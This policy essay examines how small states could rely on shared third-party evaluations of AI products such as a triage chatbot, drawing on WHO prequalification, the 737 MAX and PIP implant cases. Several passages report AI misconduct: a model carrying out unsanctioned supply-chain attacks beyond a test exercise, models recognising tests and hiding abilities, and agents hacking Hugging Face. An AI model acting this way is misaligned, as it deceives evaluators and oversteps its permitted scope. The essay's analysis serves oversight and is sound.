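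Fischer and colleagues suggest HIV self-testing tools as a low-risk trial. Only about 50 of these tools have a published study, and they don't make the diagnosis, because anyone with a positive result still needs a confirmatory test. HIV donors also pay for much of WHO's prequalification work and already use its list when they buy medicines and tests, so they might do the same for software.

HIV self-testing kits spread quickly after WHO recommended self-testing in 2016 and prequalified the first kit in 2017. The number of countries with self-testing in their national HIV strategies rose from 2 in 2015 to more than 40, then to almost 100 five years later. Because the recommendation and the prequalification came so close together, it is hard to know how much prequalification contributed.

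The article also has some evidence on whether buyers want a verdict. NICE, which advises Britain's National Health Service on treatments, endorses some digital health tools, and decision-makers value its endorsement when they choose what to fund. In 2024 Africa's public health agency launched an online marketplace that displays local tools without approving them. Fischer and colleagues found no evidence yet that charities and aid groups use it to decide what to buy. The comparison is weak because the marketplace was very new, but it suggests that a list of products and their features may not be enough to change what people buy.

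Small firms could have trouble using such a scheme. WHO's process takes up to a year and a half and costs up to $31,000 in fees. African manufacturers make fewer than 2% of the prequalified HIV medicines and none of the 62 prequalified HIV diagnostics, and Fischer and colleagues worry that the fees and the wait would keep African software firms out too. The ministry's local supplier might also have to choose between paying for an assessment and staying in business. Donors or the pool of ministries could pay the fee, which is small compared with the cost of testing a frontier model.

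The triage chatbot is riskier than the self-testing tools. The clinic's confirmatory test should catch a false positive recorded by an HIV tool, but if the chatbot tells a man having a heart attack to rest at home, there may be no second check. The ministry could have a nurse check everyone the chatbot proposes to send home, at least for the first few months. That would reduce the savings from using a chatbot, but it would show the ministry how often the chatbot was wrong.

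### Do companies act on what evaluators find?

Under WHO's scheme, a manufacturer must correct faults in its factory before its tablet goes on the list. Outside evaluators of AI models usually can't make the developer fix the problems they find. For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for public evidence that companies respond anyway. They collected 1,120 findings about frontier models from 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of these, 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard.

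The researchers judged that 179 findings met their criteria for significant risk. They could find only 25 (14%) to which the company had publicly linked a specific and proportionate response, such as a new safeguard or a limit on access. They also found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some way, but only one case involved binding action.

This doesn't prove that companies ignored 154 warnings. A company may have fixed a fault quietly, perhaps to avoid drawing attackers to it, or may already have been working on a solution. But a relying state can't tell whether a privately fixed fault is still in the product, so the ministry should assume that a published fault remains until somebody has tested for it again.

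The ministry should also ask for the fix and the new test before it signs the contract. Even the FDA has difficulty getting companies to finish the studies they promised once a drug is on sale. Companies made 85 commitments to do further studies of drugs the agency approved in 2008, and five years later they had fulfilled only 26, according to research that Carpenter and Ezell cite. A local firm that wants the ministry's business can rewrite the chatbot's instructions, make it ask every patient about chest pain, or switch to another model, but it can't make an American developer retrain its model.

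### What a relying state can do with a finding

The state has most control over its own spending. The health ministry could require every clinic to buy only chatbots with a shared assessment, and other ministries could adopt the same rule for schools or tax offices. The rule would need little new legislation and few extra staff, because someone already has to approve the contracts. Private buyers could also use the assessments, as charities use WHO's list. The rule should allow exceptions, or a clinic could lose a useful tool because nobody had assessed it yet.

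A state can also regulate the people and organisations that use the models. A medical council could forbid doctors from leaving triage to an unassessed chatbot, and a hospital could lose its licence for doing so. Drug regulation already works partly this way. Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug regulators depend on doctors who prescribe responsibly and insurers who pay only for recognised products. These rules would cover private clinics that don't seek ministry funding, but someone would have to inspect those clinics.

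By attaching conditions, the state can use a product despite its known faults. If the report shows that the chatbot does worse with young children, the ministry could limit it to adults. If nobody has tested it in the country's second language, the ministry could allow it only in the first until somebody does. It could also require the firm to report every missed emergency and reserve the right to switch the chatbot off. Malawi can also attach conditions to a tablet.

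The state may be able to do little more than issue a warning about products it neither buys nor licenses, such as the foreign chatbot on a citizen's phone. The ministry could publish the shared evaluator's results and advise people with chest pain to call an ambulance rather than ask the chatbot. It could also order internet providers to block the service, but many people would get round the block, and the rest would lose a tool they also use for schoolwork or translation. The state could fine the developer, but a large company with no office in the country might not pay.

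Open-weight models are even harder to control. A regulator can trace a faulty batch of tablets and collect what remains from pharmacies, but once people have downloaded a model, nobody knows where all the copies are. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends requiring websites that host models, such as Hugging Face, to remove harmful ones. This would make new copies harder to find, but existing copies would keep working.

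Open-weight models are also only months behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculates that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, about six. These figures come from general benchmark scores, and the gap can differ by ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) puts it at six to seven months for cybersecurity.

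Suppose the shared evaluator finds that a closed model can break into hospital computers, and the developer restricts access to it. Based on Epoch AI's figures, a small state might have about half a year before anyone could download a model with similar skills. No purchasing rule or licence would stop a criminal abroad from using that downloadable model. The finding would therefore be most useful as an early warning. The state would do better to spend those months securing its hospitals' computers than trying to ban the model.

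Shared testing could be especially valuable for open-weight models, because developers publish so little about some of them. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. It could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, and only 9 of those had a result available by launch. The companies may have run other tests privately, but a ministry choosing a model can't use unpublished results.

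A ministry that chose an open-weight model could keep a copy of the exact version that the shared evaluator tested and run it in its own clinics. The developer couldn't change or withdraw that copy. The ministry would need its own computers and technicians, or a local firm that had them, but it would know that its patients were using the tested version.

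## Who controls access to the models and to the test results?

A drug company sends WHO its dossier because it wants orders from buyers such as the Global Fund or UNICEF. An AI developer can put a model online and sell it in most of the world the same day without submitting a dossier to anyone. If a health ministry asked for one, the developer could ignore the request and lose very little. Even a willing developer may be unable to help, because in 2026 the US government twice limited who could use or test American models.

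### The June export order

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to let US security agencies test their models' hacking abilities before release. The scheme is voluntary and gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Ten days later the government used its export powers to restrict two models that Anthropic had already released.

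The order of 12 June required Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic turned off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all users, presumably because it couldn't quickly tell which ones were foreign. US officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia and elsewhere could misuse such models, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). The fear had some basis, since an early version, Mythos Preview, had found thousands of software vulnerabilities.

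ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly lost access. Some of the roughly 200 organisations with Mythos Preview kept it, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos (Constantin, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, 2026). The European Commission responded on 14 June that such measures shouldn't discriminate against partners (The News International, *EU commission reviews practical impact of Anthropic decision*, 2026). A day later Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital commissioner, called Europe a reliable partner and an economic opportunity, not a security risk (News.at, *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle*, 2026).

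On 26 June the US let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 "trusted" American organisations. The same day, OpenAI said it was restricting the release of a new model at the government's request, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported on 10 September, 90 days after the order, that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, now had access to Mythos 5.

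Small states could lose working services this way, as well as the chance to test a model. Fable 5 had been on general release, and Anthropic was still negotiating its return two weeks after the order, according to Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations* (2026). If the ministry's chatbot had run on Fable 5, it would have stopped answering patients the day Anthropic turned the model off. The ministry should therefore ask the local firm to name a second model in the contract, preferably one from another country or with open weights, and ask the shared evaluator to test the chatbot with both models.

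### The September request

The second dispute was about testing before release. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only, and didn't give it to the UK's AI Security Institute beforehand. According to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), it was the first Anthropic model that the institute hadn't received before launch. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners as quickly as possible.

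On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report the next day (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). A senior US official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared them with partners. The official also gave the reason "because they're American companies" and said this was the policy for every new frontier model. Two days before Politico's report, the companies had released Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, reportedly without the institute getting to test them first (Kelly, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026).

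The White House then reversed course. Developers could again give Britain early access to their models, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October, which Reuters summarised in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the decision covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and followed private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister.

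Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the lapse lasted 17 days, which matches the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. For Anthropic's models, it probably lasted at least 40 days, because it had already begun when Mythos 5.1 came out. The institute had not lost all access, though, because on 28 September it published a test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that it had run before that model's release.

The American case for testing first has some merit. If a new model can break into hospital computers, a few weeks of secrecy give American hospitals time to fix the weakness. But a British test is much less risky than a public launch, and a second team might find a fault that the first team missed. The head start also doesn't help hospitals in countries that don't yet know about the weakness.

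Britain got its access back because a minister could lobby the White House and because it had a large, well-known institute to offer. Thirty small health ministries would have less to offer. Washington might also think a shared evaluator that reports to thirty governments is a greater security risk than one trusted ally. The pool could ask the American or British institute to run the most sensitive tests, but this would give that institute's government more influence over the findings.

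### What each level of access can show

The public interface is enough for counting missed emergencies, but an evaluator needs more than that to answer some other questions.

| Access | What an evaluator can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the product answers ordinary users | Whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter around it |
| Safeguards turned off | What the model attempts when no filter stops it | Whether the filters work in public use |
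| Access before release | Faults that the developer could still fix before launch | Whether the developer changes the model again before selling it |
| Access to internals | Signs that the model recognises a test or is hiding an ability | How far current methods can be trusted to read those signs |

Public access is the cheapest kind of access and the hardest for a government to block, but the company still controls it. Many companies block the kinds of request that would reveal safety problems, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding third party AI research*, which draws on a review of seven AI companies' policies. If an evaluator asks a chatbot's model 300 times for a lethal drug combination, the company's software may mistake the evaluator for someone planning a poisoning. A written agreement allowing the test would prevent this without requiring the company to reveal any secrets.

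The AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's filters for cyber misuse switched off. The test was a cybersecurity exercise in which another AI simulated all the computers, so that no real attack could happen. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model carried out attacks that went beyond the exercise, and did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. With the filters on, the testers might have seen few of these attempts and concluded that the model was better behaved than it was.

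Such a test can also overstate what customers can do, because they use the model with the filters on. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, warns that its results don't reflect performance with safeguards in place. A state worried about criminals would want this kind of test to show what they could do if they got round the filters, and a separate attack on the filters to show how hard that would be.

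Access before release matters most when a fault might lead the developer to delay the launch. The ministry will buy the chatbot only after release, so it could manage without early access. But if the shared evaluator got the model a month before launch, it could have a report ready on launch day.

A model that recognises a test could behave well until the test ends. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that evaluators therefore need deeper access, including to the model's internals. Such access would help with a model that might hide an ability to attack computers, but it would add much less to a triage test, where a chatbot has no obvious reason to hide anything.

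### When access isn't enough

The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is a useful warning to governments negotiating with developers. Suppose a company gives the shared evaluator full access to a model's internals for two days, but doesn't describe the filters or allow the evaluator to publish. If the evaluator finds nothing alarming, a ministry can conclude very little. It would learn more from a month of well-designed triage tests through the public interface.

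*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists limited access, limited information and too little time as separate constraints that can make an outside evaluator's tests less rigorous. It also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. A developer and an evaluator could therefore disagree over whether a few days with the public interface is enough or the evaluator needs a month with the model's internals.

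A pool of small states should therefore negotiate for specific evidence. For the chatbot, it might ask for enough access to the exact version on sale to run 1,500 emergency cases three times each. It might also ask for a list of the filters in place, notice of any change during the test, and permission to report the results even if they are bad. Most developers could agree to these terms without giving up anything valuable, except perhaps control over whether bad results are reported.

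The evaluator also needs to keep its test cases secret. If it sends its 1,500 cases through a company's servers, the company could keep them and train its next model on them, and that model would get an excellent score without being any better with real patients. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) call for arrangements that keep both the developer's technology and the evaluator's hidden tests private. A simple partial solution is to write new cases for each round, and thirty states could share that work. The evaluator could also run the model on a secure computer that neither side fully controls, but this costs more and requires the developer to trust the computer with its model.

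### What could the evaluator pass on?

No AI institute has an arrangement like WHO's for giving confidential reports to states that rely on its evaluations. The closest thing to a plan is *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025), which considers what the British and American institutes should share with the other members of the international network.

For each kind of information, Thurnherr mainly asks whether sharing it would expose a company's secrets and whether a leak could help someone build more capable models or misuse existing ones. The answers sort the information into three groups: information to share by default, information to judge case by case, and information that the institutes should keep from the network for now but might give to a close ally.

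| Information | Thurnherr's advice | Use to the health ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Testing standards, software and lessons on running an institute | Share by default | Helpful if it has staff who can run tests |
| Results, once the model is on sale | Case by case | What it most needs before signing the contract |
| Detailed testing methods | Case by case | Lets it, or a regional partner, repeat a test |
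| Results before release | Not by default | Time to secure hospital computers |
| The unreleased model itself, or its trained parameters | Not by default | Very little |

The information that is easiest to share is therefore mostly useful to people who already know how to test models. A ministry with no such staff needs the test results, which Thurnherr is cautious about sharing. The advice also takes the point of view of the British and American institutes and concerns partners that have their own institutes. A small state outside the network might get less.

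Thurnherr's main worry about sharing results is that companies would stop cooperating. When the paper came out, both institutes depended on voluntary access, so a company whose results circulated among ten governments could refuse the next test. WHO largely avoids this problem by asking for consent country by country. An AI scheme could do the same and get consent before testing begins, when the developer doesn't yet know whether the results will be embarrassing.

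But WHO shares its reports only on products that pass. Copying that rule for AI would leave a serious gap, because a model that fails may already be on sale in every country in the pool, and its failures would be the most useful part of the report. The consent should therefore cover results on any model the developer sells, whether it passes or fails, and a developer's refusal to sign should be public.

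A leak could also do more harm than one from a medicine file. If someone leaks the details of how a company makes rifampicin tablets, the company may lose money. If someone leaks a prompt that gets a model to plan a cyber attack, criminals can use it the same day. WHO's procedure allows three named officials per country, which would be 90 people across thirty states. If each of them had a 1% chance of leaking a file in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be about 60%. With ten readers in total, it would be about 10%. (The 1% is invented, but it shows how quickly the risk grows with the number of readers.)

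The pool could reduce this risk by giving different groups access to different parts of the file. The public would see what the evaluator tested and the main results. Named officials in each country would also see the error rates for different groups of patients, examples of failures, and the developer's replies. Only the evaluator would keep the attack prompts and anything else that could help an attacker. A hospital's security team needs to know that a model can exploit a certain kind of weakness, but the team can usually repair the weakness without seeing the prompt.

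Almost nothing in the chatbot's file would be dangerous. A list of the emergencies it missed might embarrass the local firm, and the evaluator would have to keep its test cases from the developer, but neither would be much use to a criminal. A scheme could start with products like this while governments argue about the results on hacking and weapons.

Thurnherr also mentions a drawback of sharing, which is that institutes using the same methods may all miss the same fault. A pool that relies on British tests would save money, but it might want to pay someone else to repeat a few of them using different methods.

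### What might make a developer cooperate?

Joint purchasing could get a pool some of the access it needs. Suppose, using invented figures, that thirty ministries each spend $300,000 a year on a developer's models, directly or through local firms, and that the developer might keep $3 million of the $9 million total as profit. The developer should agree to help with a test through the public interface if that costs it $200,000, but refuse access to the internals if it puts the risk to its secrets at $20 million. The ministries are in a better position if several developers offer models that are good enough for triage, because the pool can buy from whichever one accepts its terms. A threat to switch developers is credible only if the ministries really would do so.

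In June, the order applied no matter how much customers were willing to pay. Evaluators have more secure access to open-weight models, because no government can easily stop them from running copies they already have.

A law that made testing a condition of sale would have more influence over developers if a whole region adopted it, or if a large market already had a similar one. The EU has the strongest version, since its AI Office can demand access and fine a developer that refuses. But the Office might ask for a model that the US government has barred the developer from sharing abroad. The developer would have to break one law or the other, or perhaps withdraw the model from Europe. Nobody knows how such a conflict would end, because the June order came before the Office's enforcement powers began in August.

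The American testing scheme gives developers a reason to share their models with one government, but it doesn't give other governments a right to the results. Under the June executive order, a developer whose model reaches a classified threshold may be asked to give US agencies access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "trusted partners". The White House completed the tests in early August and began discussing the next steps, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the administration was by then already deciding which companies could use some new models.

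There are no published criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that the public can't find out who the partners are, how the government chooses them or why a model passes. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the US standards agency publish criteria based on what a partner does, and that government-funded research centres that take no money from AI developers help assess the tests. If the criteria covered foreign public institutes, a shared evaluator could at least find out what security it would need to qualify.

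The bills in Congress that would let the US government block dangerous models could produce much better evidence, especially the SAFE AI Act, which would place government evaluators inside the companies. But small states wouldn't necessarily see any of it. They have a reason to ask now for a clause allowing the new regulator to share reports with foreign governments that sign confidentiality agreements. Without one, a stronger American regulator might leave only the US government better informed about models that everyone uses.

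*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes an international organisation that certifies countries rather than companies or models. It would check whether the United States, for example, had adequate rules for its AI developers and enforced them. Participating countries would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting specialised chips to those countries. The proposal borrows from aviation and shipping, and from the international body that lists countries with weak controls on money laundering.

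This scheme would spare a small state from negotiating with each developer. It resembles WHO's assessment of national regulators, which lets Malawi rely on a foreign agency without checking every medicine that agency has approved. But a certificate for the United States would not show whether a chatbot recognises a heart attack, so the ministry would still need a test of the product. The import ban would also be hard for a small country to enforce alone, since American AI may have helped to design, market or ship much of what it buys. Malawi could lose more from refusing those goods than the United States would lose in sales, so the scheme would need large importers, such as the EU, to adopt it first.

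## What if the shared evaluator is captured or makes a mistake?

If thirty health ministries rely on one evaluator and it passes a dangerous chatbot, all thirty may buy it. The evaluator might have made an honest mistake, or somebody might have steered it towards the wrong answer.

An evaluator is captured when its work is steered towards the interests of the companies it assesses, its funders or its host government. For example, an evaluator might omit from its summary that a chatbot missed heart attacks, because the chatbot's developer provides half the evaluator's funding. Dependence doesn't prove capture, since every evaluator needs money, staff and access from somebody, and many still publish unwelcome results. Better evidence would be a finding that changed under pressure, or a test that the evaluator avoided because a funder might dislike the result.

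WHO prequalification is a useful case because it depends on companies' fees, donors, borrowed experts and governments all at once.

### Fees and donors

Rethink Priorities estimates that about half of the prequalification budget in 2022 came from Unitaid, an international agency that funds work on HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. About 20% came from the Gates Foundation and about 30% from manufacturers' fees. These shares are rough because Rethink Priorities worked them out from interviews and older grants. WHO later reported that more than 500 manufacturers had paid $144 million in fees since 2017, or about $16 million a year. That is a little above the $13 million to $15 million that Rethink Priorities heard from experts.

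WHO depends little on any one company because so many pay fees. The average manufacturer has paid less than $300,000 in about nine years. The conflict of interest is greater for vaccines. Their annual listing fee ranges from $4,800 to $250,000, depending partly on how much the company sells because of the listing, so WHO loses income if it removes a successful vaccine. But even $250,000 is less than 1% of the programme's budget, and a scandal would probably cost WHO far more.

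An evaluator of frontier models would have far fewer companies to charge. If five developers paid equal fees, any one of them could cut the evaluator's fee income by a fifth by withdrawing.

One way to look for capture is to check whether companies that pay the evaluator more are less likely to fail. Santos and Fletcher (2022), in *Despite Reforms, WHO ‘Prequalification’ Program for Vital Medicines and Diagnostics Is Inconsistent*, report that WHO didn't publish comparable annual figures for applications received and reviewed. Without those figures, outsiders can't calculate even the overall failure rate. An AI evaluator could publish the number of applications, failures and withdrawals for each developer from the start.

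Donors have more influence over what WHO assesses than over whether a product passes. Unitaid restricts its grants to its three diseases, while most of the Gates money for prequalification comes without such conditions. BMJ Group's *World Health Organization's priorities shaped by its reliance on grants* describes a study of Gates Foundation grants to WHO as a whole. The researchers blame much of that reliance on member states, which for four decades failed to raise their own contributions in line with WHO's needs. None of this suggests that a donor got a bad medicine onto the list. But a foundation worried about engineered viruses might pay an AI evaluator to test only models' knowledge of biology, and the ministries would still not know how well the models triage patients.

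Some donors, such as the Global Fund and UNICEF, also buy products from WHO's list. They want safe medicines but also quick delivery and low prices, so it is hard to predict whether their influence would make evaluations stricter or looser.

Governments can reduce this dependence by paying more themselves. In 2025 WHO's members approved a 20% rise in their mandatory fees, the second in a row. According to Health Policy Watch's *Nations approve WHO membership fee increase as US exit squeezes budget*, the plan is to raise these fees from 16% of the core budget to 50% by 2030.

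A funder can also do damage by withdrawing its money. Cuts in foreign aid led WHO to reorganise in June 2025, and the department that runs prequalification lost 35 experienced staff that year. Rethink Priorities had estimated that the prequalification product teams had 55 to 65 people in 2022. The loss was clearly heavy, though the teams didn't necessarily lose half their people, because the department also does other work.

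The effects so far look mixed. WHO carried out 34 more inspections in 2025 than in 2024, and it met its time target for 91% of full medicine assessments, up from 76%. But it gave a first response within 90 days to only 27% of the changes that vaccine makers reported, down from 72%. It also stopped investing in a department-wide quality management system, the kind that helps an organisation catch its own errors. The reorganisation lasted until December, so the full effect may only show in the 2026 figures.

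### Staff, access and host governments

An AI tester who hopes to join a developer next year at twice the salary has a reason not to annoy it. WHO probably has less of this problem, because many of its assessors are on loan from national regulators and return to those jobs afterward. Its group for assessing finished medicines has 31 experts from 20 countries, including Botswana, Burundi and Namibia. Its clinical group has only three, from Canada and the United States, so something one person tends to overlook could affect dozens of countries. An AI evaluator could make its testers disclose any job talks with developers and wait a year before joining one, though it would have to pay them enough to accept those terms.

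Evaluators also depend on developers for access to models. METR, an American nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of AI agents, relies mainly on donations. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses a lot of free model access from the companies. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair pay for their work. A company can stop giving free access whenever it likes, so a fixed fee that the company pays before the test, whatever the result, might leave an evaluator more independent, even though pay sounds more compromising.

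METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how a developer can limit an inquiry without controlling its findings. OpenAI asked METR and another research firm, Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The two firms published 91 pages on that week, which included many of the key events, but readers have to rely on OpenAI's own report for what happened before and after it. METR had called for more independent scrutiny soon after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, before these reports came out. It wanted companies to log such incidents and independent researchers to investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

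Contact with METR then became part of a dispute inside OpenAI. The company fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings weren't about safety concerns or speaking out. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that the company told him it fired him for how he had done so. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers' letter said that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

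OpenAI hasn't said publicly what the researchers disclosed, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company has to be able to punish real leaks, but the researchers fear that the affair has made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. An evaluator would do its job less well if employees stopped telling it about odd results. An access agreement could prevent some of these disputes by naming the employees who may talk to the evaluator and the subjects they may discuss.

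A host government can put pressure on the evaluator through means such as budgets, security clearances and export permits. Washington's temporary block on British testing showed how quickly a government can use such means. The AI Security Institute also belongs to the British department that tries to attract AI companies to the country. A ministry abroad would want to know who can delay a report, though this arrangement doesn't show that ministers have softened one. WHO's experience suggests that governments other than the host can also do harm, since the United States hurt WHO by withdrawing.

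### Two approvals that other countries relied on

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. American law lets the FAA delegate much of its checking to a manufacturer's employees, and the FAA delegated a large part of this certification to Boeing. Other countries relied mainly on the FAA's work when they accepted the aircraft. Two MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people.

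In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor wrongly showed that it was too high. Experts from nine foreign aviation authorities, the FAA and NASA reviewed the certification later in 2019. They concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS, and had been too little involved in the certification, to judge independently whether Boeing's checks on it were adequate. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

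An evaluator that believes a lie has made a mistake, but it hasn't necessarily been captured. A 2020 report by a US House committee provides better evidence of capture. It described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists at Boeing's behest, including one about how to protect the MAX's rudder cables.

Countries that had accepted the FAA's certificate could still act on their own. China grounded the MAX the day after the Ethiopian crash, the European Union a day later, and the FAA a day after that. The FAA cleared a modified version in November 2020, but the European regulator completed its own review and didn't clear the plane until ten weeks later. Any small state could have grounded the planes, though few could have reviewed the flight-control software.

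An AI evaluator would also be tempted to delegate testing to the developer, which knows the model best and owns the computers it runs on. The evaluator would save money by letting the local firm run the 1,500 emergency cases and send in the scores. But it should at least rerun some of the cases itself, chosen without warning the firm.

The second failure involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. Under EU rules, a company making such devices chooses and pays a private certification body, and one certificate lets it sell the device throughout the EU. PIP chose the German firm TÜV Rheinland, then filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared.

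TÜV Rheinland's auditors visited the factory several times, but they announced their visits and checked PIP's quality system and paperwork, not the implants. PIP hid the industrial silicone before they came. French regulators discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons noticed that the implants ruptured unusually often. By then about 300,000 women around the world had the implants.

The EU's top court ruled in 2017 that certification bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices, though they had to act on signs of trouble. In 2021, a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent, although it was also a victim of the fraud. A company that can choose its certifier has little reason to choose the most suspicious one, but TÜV Rheinland's fees don't prove that it deliberately ignored the fraud.

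The US Food and Drug Administration had already inspected PIP's factory in 2000 and warned the company about how it made a different, saltwater-filled implant. PIP still kept selling implants in Europe for another ten years.

A chatbot developer could cheat in much the same way by giving the evaluator a better model than the one it sells. To catch this, the evaluator could open an account posing as an ordinary clinic, ask the chatbot some of the questions from the evaluation and compare the answers.

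### How WHO corrected its own list

In 2004 WHO inspected a laboratory in India that had run bioequivalence studies for generic HIV medicines already on its list. The inspectors found serious faults in how the laboratory had carried out and recorded the studies. In May and August WHO removed five medicines made by the Indian companies Cipla and Ranbaxy. The studies no longer supported the claim that the tablets matched the originals, though the faults didn't show that the tablets were bad. Cipla ran new studies, and WHO restored its two medicines in November.

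This is fairly good evidence against capture. WHO had just launched a campaign to get three million people onto HIV treatment by the end of 2005, and it needed cheap generics to do so. Removing the medicines from its list was embarrassing and could have interrupted treatment, but WHO did it publicly and without waiting for patients to fall ill. However, it had listed the medicines before finding the faults. The problems at Ranbaxy also went well beyond one laboratory. In 2013 the company pleaded guilty in the United States to selling adulterated drugs and making false statements to regulators.

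WHO took a similar step in 2022 with Covaxin, a COVID-19 vaccine from the Indian company Bharat Biotech. WHO had listed the vaccine for emergency use in November 2021, through a quicker process than prequalification. Its inspectors visited the factory the following March and found faults in manufacturing. In April WHO suspended supply through UN agencies and advised countries using the vaccine to take appropriate action. It also said the available data showed the vaccine was effective and raised no safety concern.

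In both cases WHO checked again after giving its approval, and it could withdraw that approval without proving that anyone had been harmed. The FAA had similar powers over the MAX but acted later than several countries that relied on the agency. An AI evaluator would need a budget for these repeat checks and a way to tell thirty ministries within hours that a chatbot had lost its listing.

### Thirty wrong decisions at once

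A single evaluator would probably make fewer mistakes than thirty small ones, but each of its mistakes would spread further. Take a chatbot with a serious fault, and suppose that each of thirty ministries has a weak evaluator with a 20% chance of missing it. On average 30 × 0.2 = 6 ministries would wrongly approve the chatbot, and 24 would catch the fault. One strong evaluator with a 5% chance of missing it would produce 30 × 0.05 = 1.5 wrong approvals on average. But it would never produce one or two. It would produce none 95% of the time and thirty the other 5%. (All these rates are illustrative.)

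The pool could hire a second strong evaluator and require a pass from both. If their errors are independent, meaning that a miss by one says nothing about whether the other will miss, the chance that both miss the fault is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If the two evaluators tend to miss the same faults, the chance is higher. With *p* as the chance that each misses the fault and *r* as the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical, the chance that both miss it is

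*p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*).

If two evaluators each err 5% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both err about 2.6% of the time, ten times the rate for independent evaluators. At a correlation of 1, the rate is 5%, the same as for a single evaluator, so the second evaluation is a waste of money.

| Arrangement | Average wrong approvals | Chance that all thirty are wrong |
|---|---|---|
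| No evaluation, and every ministry buys | 30 | 100% |
| Thirty weak evaluators with independent errors | 6 | Almost zero |
| One strong evaluator | 1.5 | 5% |
| Two strong evaluators, both must pass it, independent errors | 0.08 | 0.25% |
| Two strong evaluators, both must pass it, correlation of 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.6% |
| Two strong evaluators, either pass is enough, independent errors | 2.9 | 9.75% |

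AI evaluators' judgements could easily be highly correlated. Several national institutes use the same British software, and evaluators often borrow each other's published tests. METR receives funding from the AI Security Institute and advises the European AI Office, so the three are less independent than they look. If a model can recognise one evaluator's tests, it may well recognise another's. A second evaluator is worth more if it writes its own cases and uses a different method, such as having nurses act as patients instead of using written histories.

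The thirty weak evaluators can also warn each other, an advantage that the averages don't show. If the 24 that caught the fault told the other six, all thirty could avoid buying the chatbot. But weak evaluators also raise false alarms. If each has a 10% chance of wrongly failing a good chatbot, there is about a 96% chance that at least one of the thirty will do so. A warning from one ministry should therefore lead to another test rather than an automatic ban everywhere.

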